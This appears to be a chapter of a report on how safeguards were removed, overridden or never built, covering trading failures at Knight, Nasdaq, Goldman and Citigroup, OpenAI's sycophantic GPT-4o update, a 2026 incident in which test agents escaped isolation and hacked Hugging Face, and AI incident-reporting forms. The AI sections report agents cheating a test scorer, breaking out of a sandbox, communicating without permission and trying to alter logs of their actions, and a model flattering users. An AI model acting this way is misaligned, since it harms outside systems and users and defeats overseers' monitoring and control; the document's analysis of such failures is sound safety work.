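### The check that Nasdaq removed to start trading

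Knight lost its counting function by accident, but managers at the Nasdaq stock exchange deliberately had a check removed so that trading in Facebook's shares could begin on 18 May 2012.

To open trading in a new share, Nasdaq's software calculates the price at which the most shares will change hands and then completes all those trades together, a step known as the cross. A validation check compared the orders in the calculation with those in the matching engine, the system that carries out trades. If a customer cancelled an order during the one or two milliseconds that the calculation took, the check failed and the software calculated again. Each recalculation accounted for only one more cancellation, according to passages of the SEC's order reprinted by Courthouse News. If cancellations kept arriving, the software could keep recalculating and never open trading.

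Nasdaq had tested the system with up to 40,000 orders, but it received more than 496,000 for Facebook. When it tried to open trading at 11:05 a.m., the software entered the loop. Senior managers joined an emergency conference call. According to the law firm Seward & Kissel's summary of the SEC's order, engineers identified the validation check as the obstacle but could not find the precise cause. *Tales From The Hoodie* (2013), a digest of the order by the stockbroking firm Themis Trading, reports that the senior executive for the trading system had not known the check existed.

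The engineers suggested switching to a duplicate matching engine and deleting the lines of code that set up the check. Managers understood that the cross would then include some orders that customers had just cancelled. They planned for Nasdaq itself to take the other side of those trades, although its rules did not allow this. They did not discuss the option of telling the customers that their cancellations had failed. The SEC (2013) found that they went ahead without understanding the root cause.

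By then, the calculation was 19 minutes behind the market. When Nasdaq ran the cross just after 11:30, the software left out more than 38,000 orders, and about 30,000 of these stayed stuck for over two hours. The program that confirmed trades also malfunctioned because, unknown to Nasdaq, it depended on a successful validation check. Brokers could not tell what they owned. One large firm asked Nasdaq to halt trading, but managers did not reconsider their decision to continue. When Nasdaq released 13,000 of the stuck orders at about 1:50 p.m., Facebook's share price fell by 93 cents within a minute, as The Register's *SEC slams NASDAQ with $10m fine for Facebook IPOcalypse* (2013) reported.

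The validation check had failed correctly, because the two sets of orders did not match. Managers expected the mismatch to be a few last-moment cancellations, but it covered 19 minutes of orders. With the check still in place, Nasdaq could not have opened trading on such old information. It would have had to delay the opening further, which would have been embarrassing and perhaps costly, but customers' orders would not have become stuck in this way.

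However, the check had also helped cause the problem. Without it, the first calculation at 11:05 would have missed only a few milliseconds of cancellations. The original weakness was that the check could not cope with heavy trading, which a test with a realistic number of orders might have exposed.

This removal is a borderline example of a design-time decision because it came only minutes before the harm. But managers did change how the system worked before they ran the operation that went wrong. Among the trading failures, this is also the clearest case of someone dropping a check to save time.

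### Blocks and warnings that staff could override

At Goldman Sachs and Citigroup, automatic checks responded to an error, but staff could override them. Goldman's error occurred on 20 August 2013, just after the firm introduced software to match its own possible options trades with customers' orders. (An option is a right to buy or sell something, such as a share, at a set price.) A configuration mistake turned internal expressions of interest into real orders, all priced at $1. The SEC (2015) found that Goldman sent about 16,000 of them to exchanges in less than an hour.

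Goldman had circuit breakers that blocked outgoing options messages when the rate became too high. An employee in the unit that monitored its trading systems lifted the blocks repeatedly before the market opened and for two minutes afterwards, according to SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule*. The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015) reported that the employee believed he had the authority to do this and that nobody objected.

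Goldman had not told the monitoring unit about the new software, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Goldman Sachs Pays Fine for Roiling Options Market in 2013* (2015). This may help explain why the employee lifted the blocks, since someone unaware of the change could easily have mistaken them for false alarms. But he also acted without authorisation from the options traders, and Goldman had not made sure that its staff knew or understood its policy on lifting blocks.

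Goldman had also set much looser price checks before the market opened than during regular trading. The SEC found that price bands similar to the daytime ones would have blocked thousands of the $1 orders. Goldman's use of stricter checks during the day shows that it could run them, but not how many genuine orders they would have blocked before the opening. The exchanges later cancelled or repriced many of the trades under their rules on obvious mistakes, so Goldman lost about $38 million instead of a possible $500 million.

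At Citigroup, the person who made the mistake could also dismiss the warnings about it. Linklaters' *The Citi fat finger fines and UI design* explains that on 2 May 2022 a trader in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but typed the value into the field for the number of units. This created a basket worth $444 billion. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a UK regulator, found that Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The other $189 billion went to a program designed to sell in portions over the rest of the day, and $1.4 billion reached the market before the trader noticed and cancelled the trades about ten minutes later.

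The basket had triggered some hard blocks and hundreds of soft warnings. The trader could override the pop-up alert without scrolling down to read its warnings, according to The Independent's *Regulators fine Citigroup after £1.1bn of equities sold in 'fat-finger' error*. Linklaters suggests that the screen design may have trained traders to do this.

Such a warning is weak protection against a slip, because the person who made the slip does not know there is anything to look for. A hard limit on the value of the whole basket would not have depended on the trader's attention. Even if Citigroup had set that limit at $10 billion, more than 170 times the intended sale, it would have stopped this order.

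### A backup that did not take over

Protection can also fail without anyone choosing to remove or override it. On 22 August 2013, two days after Goldman's error, a fault at Nasdaq shut down much of the US stock market for hours. WatersTechnology's *Nasdaq Apologizes for Trading Disruption, Cites NYSE as Catalyst* reports Nasdaq's explanation. Another exchange, NYSE Arca, repeatedly connected and disconnected, sending bursts of more than 26,000 quote updates per second through each connection. Nasdaq had tested its system to 10,000. Nasdaq said a "latent flaw" in its software then prevented the backup from taking over.

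In the Facebook case, Nasdaq's managers knew they were running without the validation check. In August 2013 Nasdaq had a backup and apparently expected it to work. An investigator would learn more by asking why earlier tests had not revealed the backup's flaw than by looking for someone who removed it. On both occasions Nasdaq received far more traffic than it had tested for. However, the explanation for the later outage comes from Nasdaq itself, which put considerable emphasis on a rival's behaviour.

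### Why the SEC's findings are so exact

The SEC could identify the controls Knight lacked because it had already listed the controls that brokers must have. It adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, six months after the "flash crash", when the Dow Jones share index briefly fell by more than 1,000 points. The rule applies to brokers with direct access to exchanges and other trading venues.

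| What the rule requires | What the SEC found at Knight |
|---|---|
| Controls to stop orders that exceed preset capital limits | No automatic link between limits and orders |
| Controls to stop erroneous or duplicate orders | No adequate check on orders leaving SMARS |
| A written description of the controls | An incomplete and partly inaccurate document |
| Regular reviews of whether the controls work | Reviews that did not consider a malfunction in SMARS |
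| A yearly certificate from the chief executive that the controls comply | A certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply |

Under such a rule, a missing control is a violation even if it causes no loss. The SEC found that Knight had been in breach since at least July 2011, more than a year before its error. It also treated the wording of the certificate as a violation, though it accepted that this was an unintentional drafting error. It found that Goldman calculated its use of capital only every 30 minutes and had no automatic way to stop orders at the limit. This was a breach even though the SEC said it had nothing to do with the options incident.

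The rule also partly addresses the problem of hindsight, because the SEC had told brokers to install these controls almost two years before Knight's loss. But the rule requires controls that are "reasonably designed", and knowing about a $460 million loss could still influence a judgement about what was reasonable.

Britain has similar requirements. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined Citigroup's London trading business £33.88 million. The breaches listed in its *Final Notice* (2024) include a breach of the rule that firms must have effective systems and risk controls for algorithmic trading. According to the barristers' chambers 11KBW (2024), this was the authority's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules. With the FCA's separate penalty, Citigroup paid about £61.6 million. The Bank of England announced that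 the failings dated back to April 2018, four years before the trader's mistake.

The market access rule covers brokers, and the SEC charged Nasdaq mainly with breaking its own trading rules. In the federal court opinion *In re Facebook, Inc., IPO Securities and Derivative Litigation*, Sweet (2013) noted that the SEC had found technical violations resulting from the decision to go ahead with the cross, but had not found the decision itself unlawful. That decision involved the most deliberate removal of a check in these cases.

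### What the regulators did not explain

The SEC could prove Knight's breaches without explaining the decisions behind them. It gave a technical reason for moving the counting function in 2005 but did not report who moved it, whether anyone thought about the effect on Power Peg, or why Knight left the old code on its servers.

The SEC also did not establish that Knight was in a hurry in 2012 or attribute the missed server to haste. It had approved the New York Stock Exchange programme only on 3 July, four weeks before the programme began, which might suggest time pressure, but Knight could have started work earlier.

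The SEC called Knight's violations "wilful". In US securities law, this means only that the firm knew what it was doing, whether or not it knew it was breaking a rule. The finding therefore does not show that anyone at Knight recognised the danger and accepted it.

The SEC was also cautious about cause and effect. It said that several missing procedures "could have" prevented Knight's error, and that precautions when Goldman changed its software "would likely have" prevented the options incident. These judgements are plausible, but they are weaker evidence than a replay would be.

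Knight, Goldman and Nasdaq all settled without admitting or denying the findings, so none of them contested the SEC's account at a hearing. The penalties were also small compared with the sums at stake. Knight agreed to pay $12 million (SEC, 2013), less than 3% of what it had lost. Themis Trading pointed out that Nasdaq's $10 million penalty was smaller than its $10.8 million profit on Facebook shares it had traded against its own rules.

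The evidence about motive is strongest for Nasdaq, because managers discussed the validation check on a call and the SEC could establish what they knew, what they expected and which alternative they did not discuss.

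## What has been found behind incidents with AI models?

The SEC could demand records and testimony from Knight, but for two incidents at OpenAI, the main evidence is the company's own post-mortem. In April 2025, OpenAI released a model update that made its chatbot, ChatGPT, flatter users and encourage bad impulses. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems.

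### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By 27 April the company could see the problem, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

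A fuller explanation followed on 2 May in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI had several kinds of check before a launch:

| Check | Result for this update |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Safety tests, mostly for misuse by malicious users | Did not cover sycophancy |
| Hands-on testing by experienced staff | Some testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off |
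| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |

OpenAI had to decide whether to hold the update back on the testers' judgement alone. OpenAI launched it because users in the trial had responded well, and later described this as "the wrong call". Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was overruling the testers on the basis of the automated tests and the user trial.

However, the testers' warning was vague. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but no tester explicitly reported it, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. It is also unclear how often testers had felt the same about earlier updates that turned out well.

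OpenAI is easier to fault for having no launch test for sycophancy. Its published principles for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. The test belongs in the "never built" category, with unusually good evidence that OpenAI already thought the problem mattered. OpenAI did not report trying such a test on the withdrawn version, so it is uncertain whether one would have caught the fault.

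Training had weakened another check. OpenAI trains a model partly by scoring its responses and making high-scoring ones more likely. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. This seems to have been accidental, as when Knight disabled its counting function, because each change had seemed beneficial on its own.

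The user trial was poorly suited to catching flattery because it measured whether users were pleased, and the new score had already rewarded the model for pleasing them. A model that had learned to flatter people would tend to do well on both the score and the trial. The testers' assessment did not share this weakness because they were judging the model against OpenAI's principles.

OpenAI did not mention a deadline or a cost saving in its account. The company promised to add tests for sycophancy, and to block a launch over bad behaviour even if the only evidence was staff judgement. Those promises concerned launches, but the agents that caused the 2026 incident were still in internal testing, and most ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to release.

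### Which safeguards were off when agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left an isolated test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI said in a technical report of 26 August that the agents had run their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, taken credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

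The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security weaknesses. An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sold to customers, played a smaller part. OpenAI concluded that the agents were trying to do well on the test by cheating. OpenAI had also made the test unusually frustrating. It included 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of the company's models had ever solved, and OpenAI let some agents work on them for far longer than its public products allow.

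OpenAI ran the agents without several protections that its customers' versions have. Fortune (2026) noted that the company had turned off limits on purpose to see what the models could do. After the incident, OpenAI tested how much the missing protections would have helped:

| Safeguard | During the July tests | OpenAI's later finding |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous hacking requests | Off | They would have flagged the agents' high-risk responses as unsafe |
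| Instructions and tooling from its coding product, Codex | Short, generic instructions instead | They can cut attacks on outside infrastructure to under 1% of the baseline |
| A second model that reviews risky actions before they happen | Absent | It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested |
| Monitoring of the models' written reasoning | Focused mainly on staff's use of coding agents | The newer version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach |

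OpenAI said it switched off safeguards to measure the models' full capability, so that it could design suitable protection before a release. That is a good reason for turning off the classifiers. ExploitGym consists of dangerous hacking tasks. A classifier that blocks such tasks would have prevented the break-in, but only because the test could not have run.

The same reason is less convincing for the other protections. A model instructed to stay within bounds could still attack the software it has been assigned, and a reviewer could allow that attack while blocking one on another company. Either protection might have lowered some scores, for instance by interrupting legitimate attempts, but OpenAI could have measured that effect and decided whether to accept it.

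Monitoring can alert staff without blocking the model, so it does not have to interfere with a test. OpenAI had long monitored the reasoning of some internal agents, so it knew the method was practical. It wrote that this work had been "particularly focused on internal coding usage" and less on research. OpenAI may have monitored some research runs, but the newer system was not monitoring these agents in July. This is closest to the "not carried over" category, because OpenAI had a working check in one part of the company and did not fully extend it to another part where the models had fewer restrictions.

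### The alert of 27 June and the restart on 7 July

OpenAI had several chances to intervene before the attack. Its report gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent communicating without permission, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July incident did not learn how significant this was |
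| 27 June | A security tool detected suspicious activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and responders found that they had gained administrator control of it | Staff took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses they had found and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
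| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | None |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | None |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led staff to the agents' activity | OpenAI stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July and that Europe's rules may not cover the unreleased model.

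The decision on 27 June is the more understandable of the two. The responders saw hacking activity during a hacking test, which may have seemed normal, and they may also have been handling many harmless alerts. But they had already worked out that the agents were communicating improperly and using an internal service to move through the network, which the test did not require.

By 7 July OpenAI had much less reason to trust the test environment, because agents had just taken control of part of it. The company closed the route it knew about, but it restarted the tests with the same models and without the extra monitoring. Knight had likewise fixed only the specific faults after its 2011 trading error.

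The restart was a design-time decision, and it probably mattered more than the response to the alert. Stopping the single run on 27 June might have changed little, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in later runs. Keeping all the cybersecurity tests closed until staff understood what had happened in May and June would have prevented the July attack.

### What tests with hindsight can show

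OpenAI's finding on instructions comes from an experiment it ran after the incident, using a new test it built to measure how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task. It compared models that had the short research instructions with models that had Codex's instructions and tooling. Changing these while keeping the task the same is a reasonable way to isolate their effect. However, OpenAI described the experiments as preliminary, and its statement that the rate "can drop" to less than 1% of the baseline may describe a favourable case.

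Even a hundredfold reduction does not guarantee safety when a company runs many agents. If each of 1,000 agents has a 10% chance of attacking an outside system, about 100 will do it. Reducing each agent's chance to 0.1% lowers the expected number of attackers to one, but if the agents act independently, the chance of at least one attack is still 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. The real agents built on one another's discoveries, so having far fewer attackers might have prevented an attack that took several agents to complete. The better instructions would probably have made the Hugging Face attack much smaller and might have prevented it.

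The finding on monitoring is weaker evidence about what OpenAI could have done in July. The investigators at the imaginary swimming pool replayed old readings through the original program, whereas OpenAI considered how its current system would have handled the July runs. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI explained that it had used hindsight to make its monitor better at detecting this kind of behaviour when it reviewed past runs. If the current system includes those improvements, it benefits from hindsight that no monitor could have had in July.

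A replay of this kind can still show that the evidence was available. Some of it was plain, such as one agent's remark in its reasoning that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". A monitor built before July, with a general instruction to look for unauthorised access, might well have detected that remark. OpenAI could test this by running the June version of its monitor on the July records.

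It would also have to count the monitor's false alarms on ordinary tests, as the investigators did at the pool. The technical report gives no false-alarm rate with the estimate of more than a day's warning.

An earlier alert would have prevented the attack only if someone had acted on it. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, staff received an alert and let the run continue. OpenAI has since told responders to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Under the June response procedure, an earlier alert might not have prevented the attack, so OpenAI's estimate is most convincing as evidence for the new monitor and the new rule together.

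OpenAI, like Volvo, was testing its own products, so an independent test like Thatcham's would make its results more credible. An outside tester would need the instructions that the agents received in July, because they are the baseline for the 1% figure. OpenAI has described those instructions but not published them.

### Was it haste or surprise?

In its explanation, OpenAI emphasised how capable its models had become. It called the incident a "warning shot" and attributed the agents' behaviour to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence and influence from other agents. It also wrote that its earlier controls had balanced security and usefulness based on how it understood the threat at the time.

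The agents found security weaknesses that nobody had known about, so some of the surprise was genuine. But surprise cannot fully explain the restart, because by then OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet without permission and take over an internal service. Although it may not have expected them to attack another company, it had evidence that they would break out of a test.

Some staff gave a different explanation. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) carries a New York Times report that two employees emailed top executives months before the incident, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures as a result.

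The messages, which the reporters saw, are strong evidence that somebody identified the missing check beforehand and direct evidence of time pressure. They do not establish that a release date caused this decision, because the report does not connect the emails to the ExploitGym runs and the model behind most of the attack had no release date. However, OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the same environment, so pressure to release commercial models could have affected the safeguards around both models.

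*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the New York Times report, includes OpenAI's reply. A spokesman said the company took every safety concern seriously and had dedicated channels for reporting them, but he accepted that it needed to improve faster.

Some OpenAI staff raised concerns about security practices even before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026). David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned and criticised its practice of releasing products and improving the safeguards when problems appear. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his view that this approach "guarantees periodic failures". His criticism applies even when nobody is in a hurry,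 because a company that adds a safeguard only after a problem appears won't have it the first time it is needed.

It is still unclear whether monitoring was also disabled before this. On 2 September Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive to ask again about reported cases in which monitoring systems "were disconnected during earlier tests" (Casar, 2026). He considered the reply to earlier questions inadequate and said that no OpenAI document had described, confirmed or denied the cases. His wording doesn't specify who disconnected the systems. It would be another early warning about the agents if they did it, whereas disconnection by staff would be a further decision to disable a check, and a more deliberate one than failing to extend monitoring to research.

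Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. These incidents make it less likely that OpenAI's management or culture alone explains the problem. They are compatible with both of the other explanations, because competing developers may face the same time pressure and the same surprises.

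### What the outside reviewers could examine

OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, and they published a 91-page report on the same day as OpenAI's. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had taken part in the attack. They also found that, contrary to a common account, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to make the automatic scorer accept their answers to the test as legitimate. The agents had already found a way to produce those answers.

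Casar wrote that the review's investigators had six days of supervised access, did not see all of the models' output, and could not rule out errors in their own AI-assisted analysis. He gave the period they could examine as 26 June to 13 July, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Both periods leave out the signs in May and the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, and the shorter one also leaves out the alert of 27 June.

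A more important limit for anyone trying to trace the incident to a decision was that OpenAI commissioned the review to assess how the models behaved. The investigators could use about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including their reasoning, to explain what the agents did, but not why OpenAI had left research runs without better monitoring or who approved the restart. To find that out, they would need emails, meeting notes and interviews about those decisions, as the House committee had for the 737 MAX.

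METR nevertheless thanked OpenAI for the data and for arranging conversations with staff, and called the arrangement an "excellent precedent". Few companies let outsiders read such records after an incident. The transcripts also appear reasonably reliable. Some agents tried to alter the records of their own actions, but OpenAI found that the attempts it observed did not affect the logs its graders and monitors received.

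Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety employees, two of whom had worked on its investigation of the incident. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI accused the three of breaking its rules on handling information and did not link their dismissal to METR or the incident. Korbak said the company had told him he was fired because of how he communicated with METR. In a joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argued that the freedom to work closely with outside experts is itself a safety mechanism. They feared that OpenAI might use the firings to justify giving auditors less access.

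### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI shut down the research model and stopped all training that used it by 25 July. It also paused AI training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). By late August it had extended monitoring of models' reasoning to training and test runs of its most advanced models, and it aimed to cover every use in which a model has access to tools. Staff now receive the most serious alerts at any hour and can end the run.

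The company also put high-risk tests behind two separate layers of network isolation, so that a fault in one should not let an agent out. It was still developing some of the other measures, including an automatic shutdown for tests when nobody answers an alert and a clearer rule about who can pause a run and who can approve its restart. Uncertainty about that authority may have mattered in June and July. On-call staff judged one alert, and different leaders handled the next without knowing the full significance of what colleagues had seen in May.

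By the end of September OpenAI had slowed some of its research while it strengthened these protections, according to its spokesman. It has not restored every safeguard that was off in July. It still runs tests of hacking ability without the classifiers that would block them, and relies on stronger isolation and monitoring to contain the models.

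## Do AI incident reports record these decisions?

Outsiders can reconstruct much of the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI and its invited reviewers published long reports. Few AI incidents get that much attention. For most, the lasting record is a form that a company sends to a regulator or an entry in a public database. None of the main forms has a field for a removed safeguard or for who approved its removal. Two European forms come closest because they require companies to explain what caused the incident.

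Two of the main reporting schemes are voluntary and public. The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI incident monitor and published a common reporting framework in 2025. The others are legal requirements: NHTSA's crash-reporting order in the United States, two articles of the European Union's AI Act, and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models.

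| Scheme | Who reports | What they report | Deadline | Where an earlier decision could appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone | Harm or near harm involving AI | None | Description, linked articles |
| OECD framework | Anyone | Harm, or an event that could plausibly lead to it | None | Description, a question on how AI was involved |
| NHTSA order | Companies that NHTSA names, currently 106 | Certain crashes with automation engaged | 5 days, or the middle of the next month for minor crashes | Narrative |
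| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for the gravest disruption | Questions on root causes and risk assessment |
| AI Act, Article 55, with its code of practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Chain of events, root cause analysis |
| SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Short description |

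The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

### What the public databases leave out

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) describes the OECD framework, which has 29 questions selected from 88 candidates in four existing schemes. Only seven are mandatory: a title, a description, how the AI system was involved, who is reporting, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The name of the organisation that developed or deployed the system is optional.

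The team included ten questions because at least three of the four schemes already had them, and it added the other 19 to fill gaps. None of the 29 concerns earlier safeguards. The closest is the question on how AI was involved, which allows human error as an answer, including error by a developer. The framework's example is a data scientist who trains a model on flawed data. But "error" is a poor description of a deliberate decision. Uber chose to leave Volvo's braking off, and OpenAI chose to run its tests without classifiers.

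The form is short partly because members of the public may fill it in, and they rarely know how a company designed its product. Perset and colleagues accept that some regulators may want more information about causes and mitigations from people with privileged access.

The AI Incident Database has two classification schemes. One describes harms in detail. The other, called Goals, Methods and Failures, includes the causes of a failure, but only technical ones. Ezell and colleagues give the example of Luda, a Korean chatbot whose offensive remarks about minorities the database attributed to "distributional bias". That label may be correct, but it doesn't show whether the developer had considered a filter, tested for the problem or decided to launch anyway.

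The database also classifies incidents by whether they occurred during development or deployment. HSE's analysis of 34 control-system failures was more useful for tracing decisions because it sorted them by when the primary cause arose.

Both public collections rely heavily on news articles, so they seldom record decisions that companies have kept private. Wei and Heim (2025) add in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that independent databases lack support from industry and government. Most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society.

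### What carmakers have to tell NHTSA

Regulators can demand facts that journalists cannot get. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 2025, carmakers, equipment makers and operators must report certain crashes on public roads if the vehicle's automation was engaged during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. They must report within five days if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For self-driving vehicles, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle needs towing. Companies that fail to report properly risk penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

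The National Archives' *Request for Disposition Authority* (2024) describes NHTSA's incident report form as having sections on the vehicle, the scene, the crash and what happened afterwards, followed by a narrative. That description predates the 2025 amendment, which cut some fields. The older field definitions, in NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), include the hardware and software versions and whether the person responsible for the vehicle was a consumer, a test operator or someone working remotely. An investigator could use a version number to find a design change, but only if the company also supplied its change history.

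One field can reveal a missing safeguard. Companies must state whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain, the conditions for which its maker designed the automation. If a driver was using a system like Autopilot outside those conditions, the answer shows that the car allowed it. This field, the version of the automation and the narrative are the only three that a company can ask NHTSA to keep confidential.

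### Questions about causes in the EU's forms

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education or access to public benefits, to report serious incidents to national authorities. Until it has told the authorities, a provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This protects some of the evidence an investigator would need, such as the settings in use at the time.

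The European Commission's *Reporting Template* (2025), a draft form for these reports, requires the provider to give its view of "possible root causes" in the final report. The provider must also state whether it has reviewed its risk assessment and, if so, whether the assessment is still adequate. These are the only questions in any of the forms about a document the company wrote before the incident. A provider could still answer that a model misread an input and that the risk assessment remains adequate, without mentioning that somebody had removed a check on such inputs.

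When the European Commission published its draft guidance in September 2025, it expected the Article 73 duty to begin in August 2026, according to *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). But a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper gives the new dates for high-risk obligations as 2 December 2027 for many stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws.

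According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay applies to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so its start date may not have moved. But the rules that define a high-risk system are among those delayed, and without them it is unclear who would have to report. Few Article 73 reports are therefore likely before December 2027.

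Under Article 55, which is already in force, the European Union (2024) requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The deadlines in days come from a code of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply.

The European Commission (2025) left these reports out of its draft guidelines on Article 73. They have a separate form, which the Commission published on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*.

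Under the code, a developer must describe the chain of events that led to the incident and analyse its root causes. The analysis must cover the model's outputs and the factors behind them, including "any failures or circumventions of systemic risk mitigations" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The developer can leave the root cause analysis out of its first report and supply it later.

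This is the closest any of the forms comes to a question about safeguards, but the wording doesn't clearly cover a safeguard that staff switched off or never built. Such a safeguard didn't run and miss something, so it didn't fail, and no attacker had to find a way past it, so it wasn't circumvented. A candid company would probably include it among the other factors, but a company that read the wording narrowly might not.

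### Short descriptions under state law

SB 53 requires much less explanation. A developer's report to California's emergency services office must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The last item could at least alert officials to an incident during internal testing, like OpenAI's.

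However, few events qualify as critical safety incidents. Three of the four kinds involve death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours.

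### Filling in the forms for the Tempe crash

Two known cases can show how much these differences matter. Suppose that Uber had honestly answered every question about the Tempe crash but volunteered nothing. This scenario is hypothetical because NHTSA first issued its order three years after the crash, and the AI Act leaves most rules on vehicles to other EU laws.

| Upstream decision | OECD framework | NHTSA order | Draft Article 73 form |
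|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving Volvo's braking off | Only if volunteered | Only if volunteered | Probably, as a root cause |
| Delaying and limiting Uber's own braking | Only if volunteered | Only if volunteered | Probably, as a root cause |
| Removing the second operator | Only if volunteered | Only if volunteered | Possibly |
| Having no formal safety plan | Only if volunteered | Only if volunteered | Possibly, through the question on risk assessment |
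| Who approved each decision | Only if volunteered | Only if volunteered | Only if volunteered |

On NHTSA's form, Uber would have accurately reported that its driving system was engaged, that a test operator was in the car and that a pedestrian had died. A reader would have had no reason to suspect that the car had left the factory with a second braking system, or that Uber used to put two people in each car.

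Uber already knew those facts, so it could have supplied them without an investigation. But working out whether Volvo's braking would have saved Herzberg took simulations and a track test. A form could therefore collect the known facts within days, even if the analysis took months.

The answers in the last column depend on how the company understands "root cause". Uber could have named the operator's inattention as the root cause. The NTSB later gave that inattention as the probable cause.

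### Filling in the forms for the Hugging Face incident

For this incident, it is possible to compare a hypothetical report with a real database entry.

| Upstream decision | OECD framework | AI Incident Database's own summary | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off the classifiers | Only if volunteered | Absent | Probably, as a contributing factor |
| Giving the agents short, generic instructions | Only if volunteered | Absent | Yes, as an input to the model |
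| Not extending monitoring to these tests | Only if volunteered | Absent | Possibly |
| Letting the run continue after the alert of 27 June | Only if volunteered | Absent | Probably, in the chain of events |
| Restarting tests on 7 July | Only if volunteered | Absent | Probably, in the chain of events |
| Who approved each decision | Only if volunteered | Absent | Only if volunteered |

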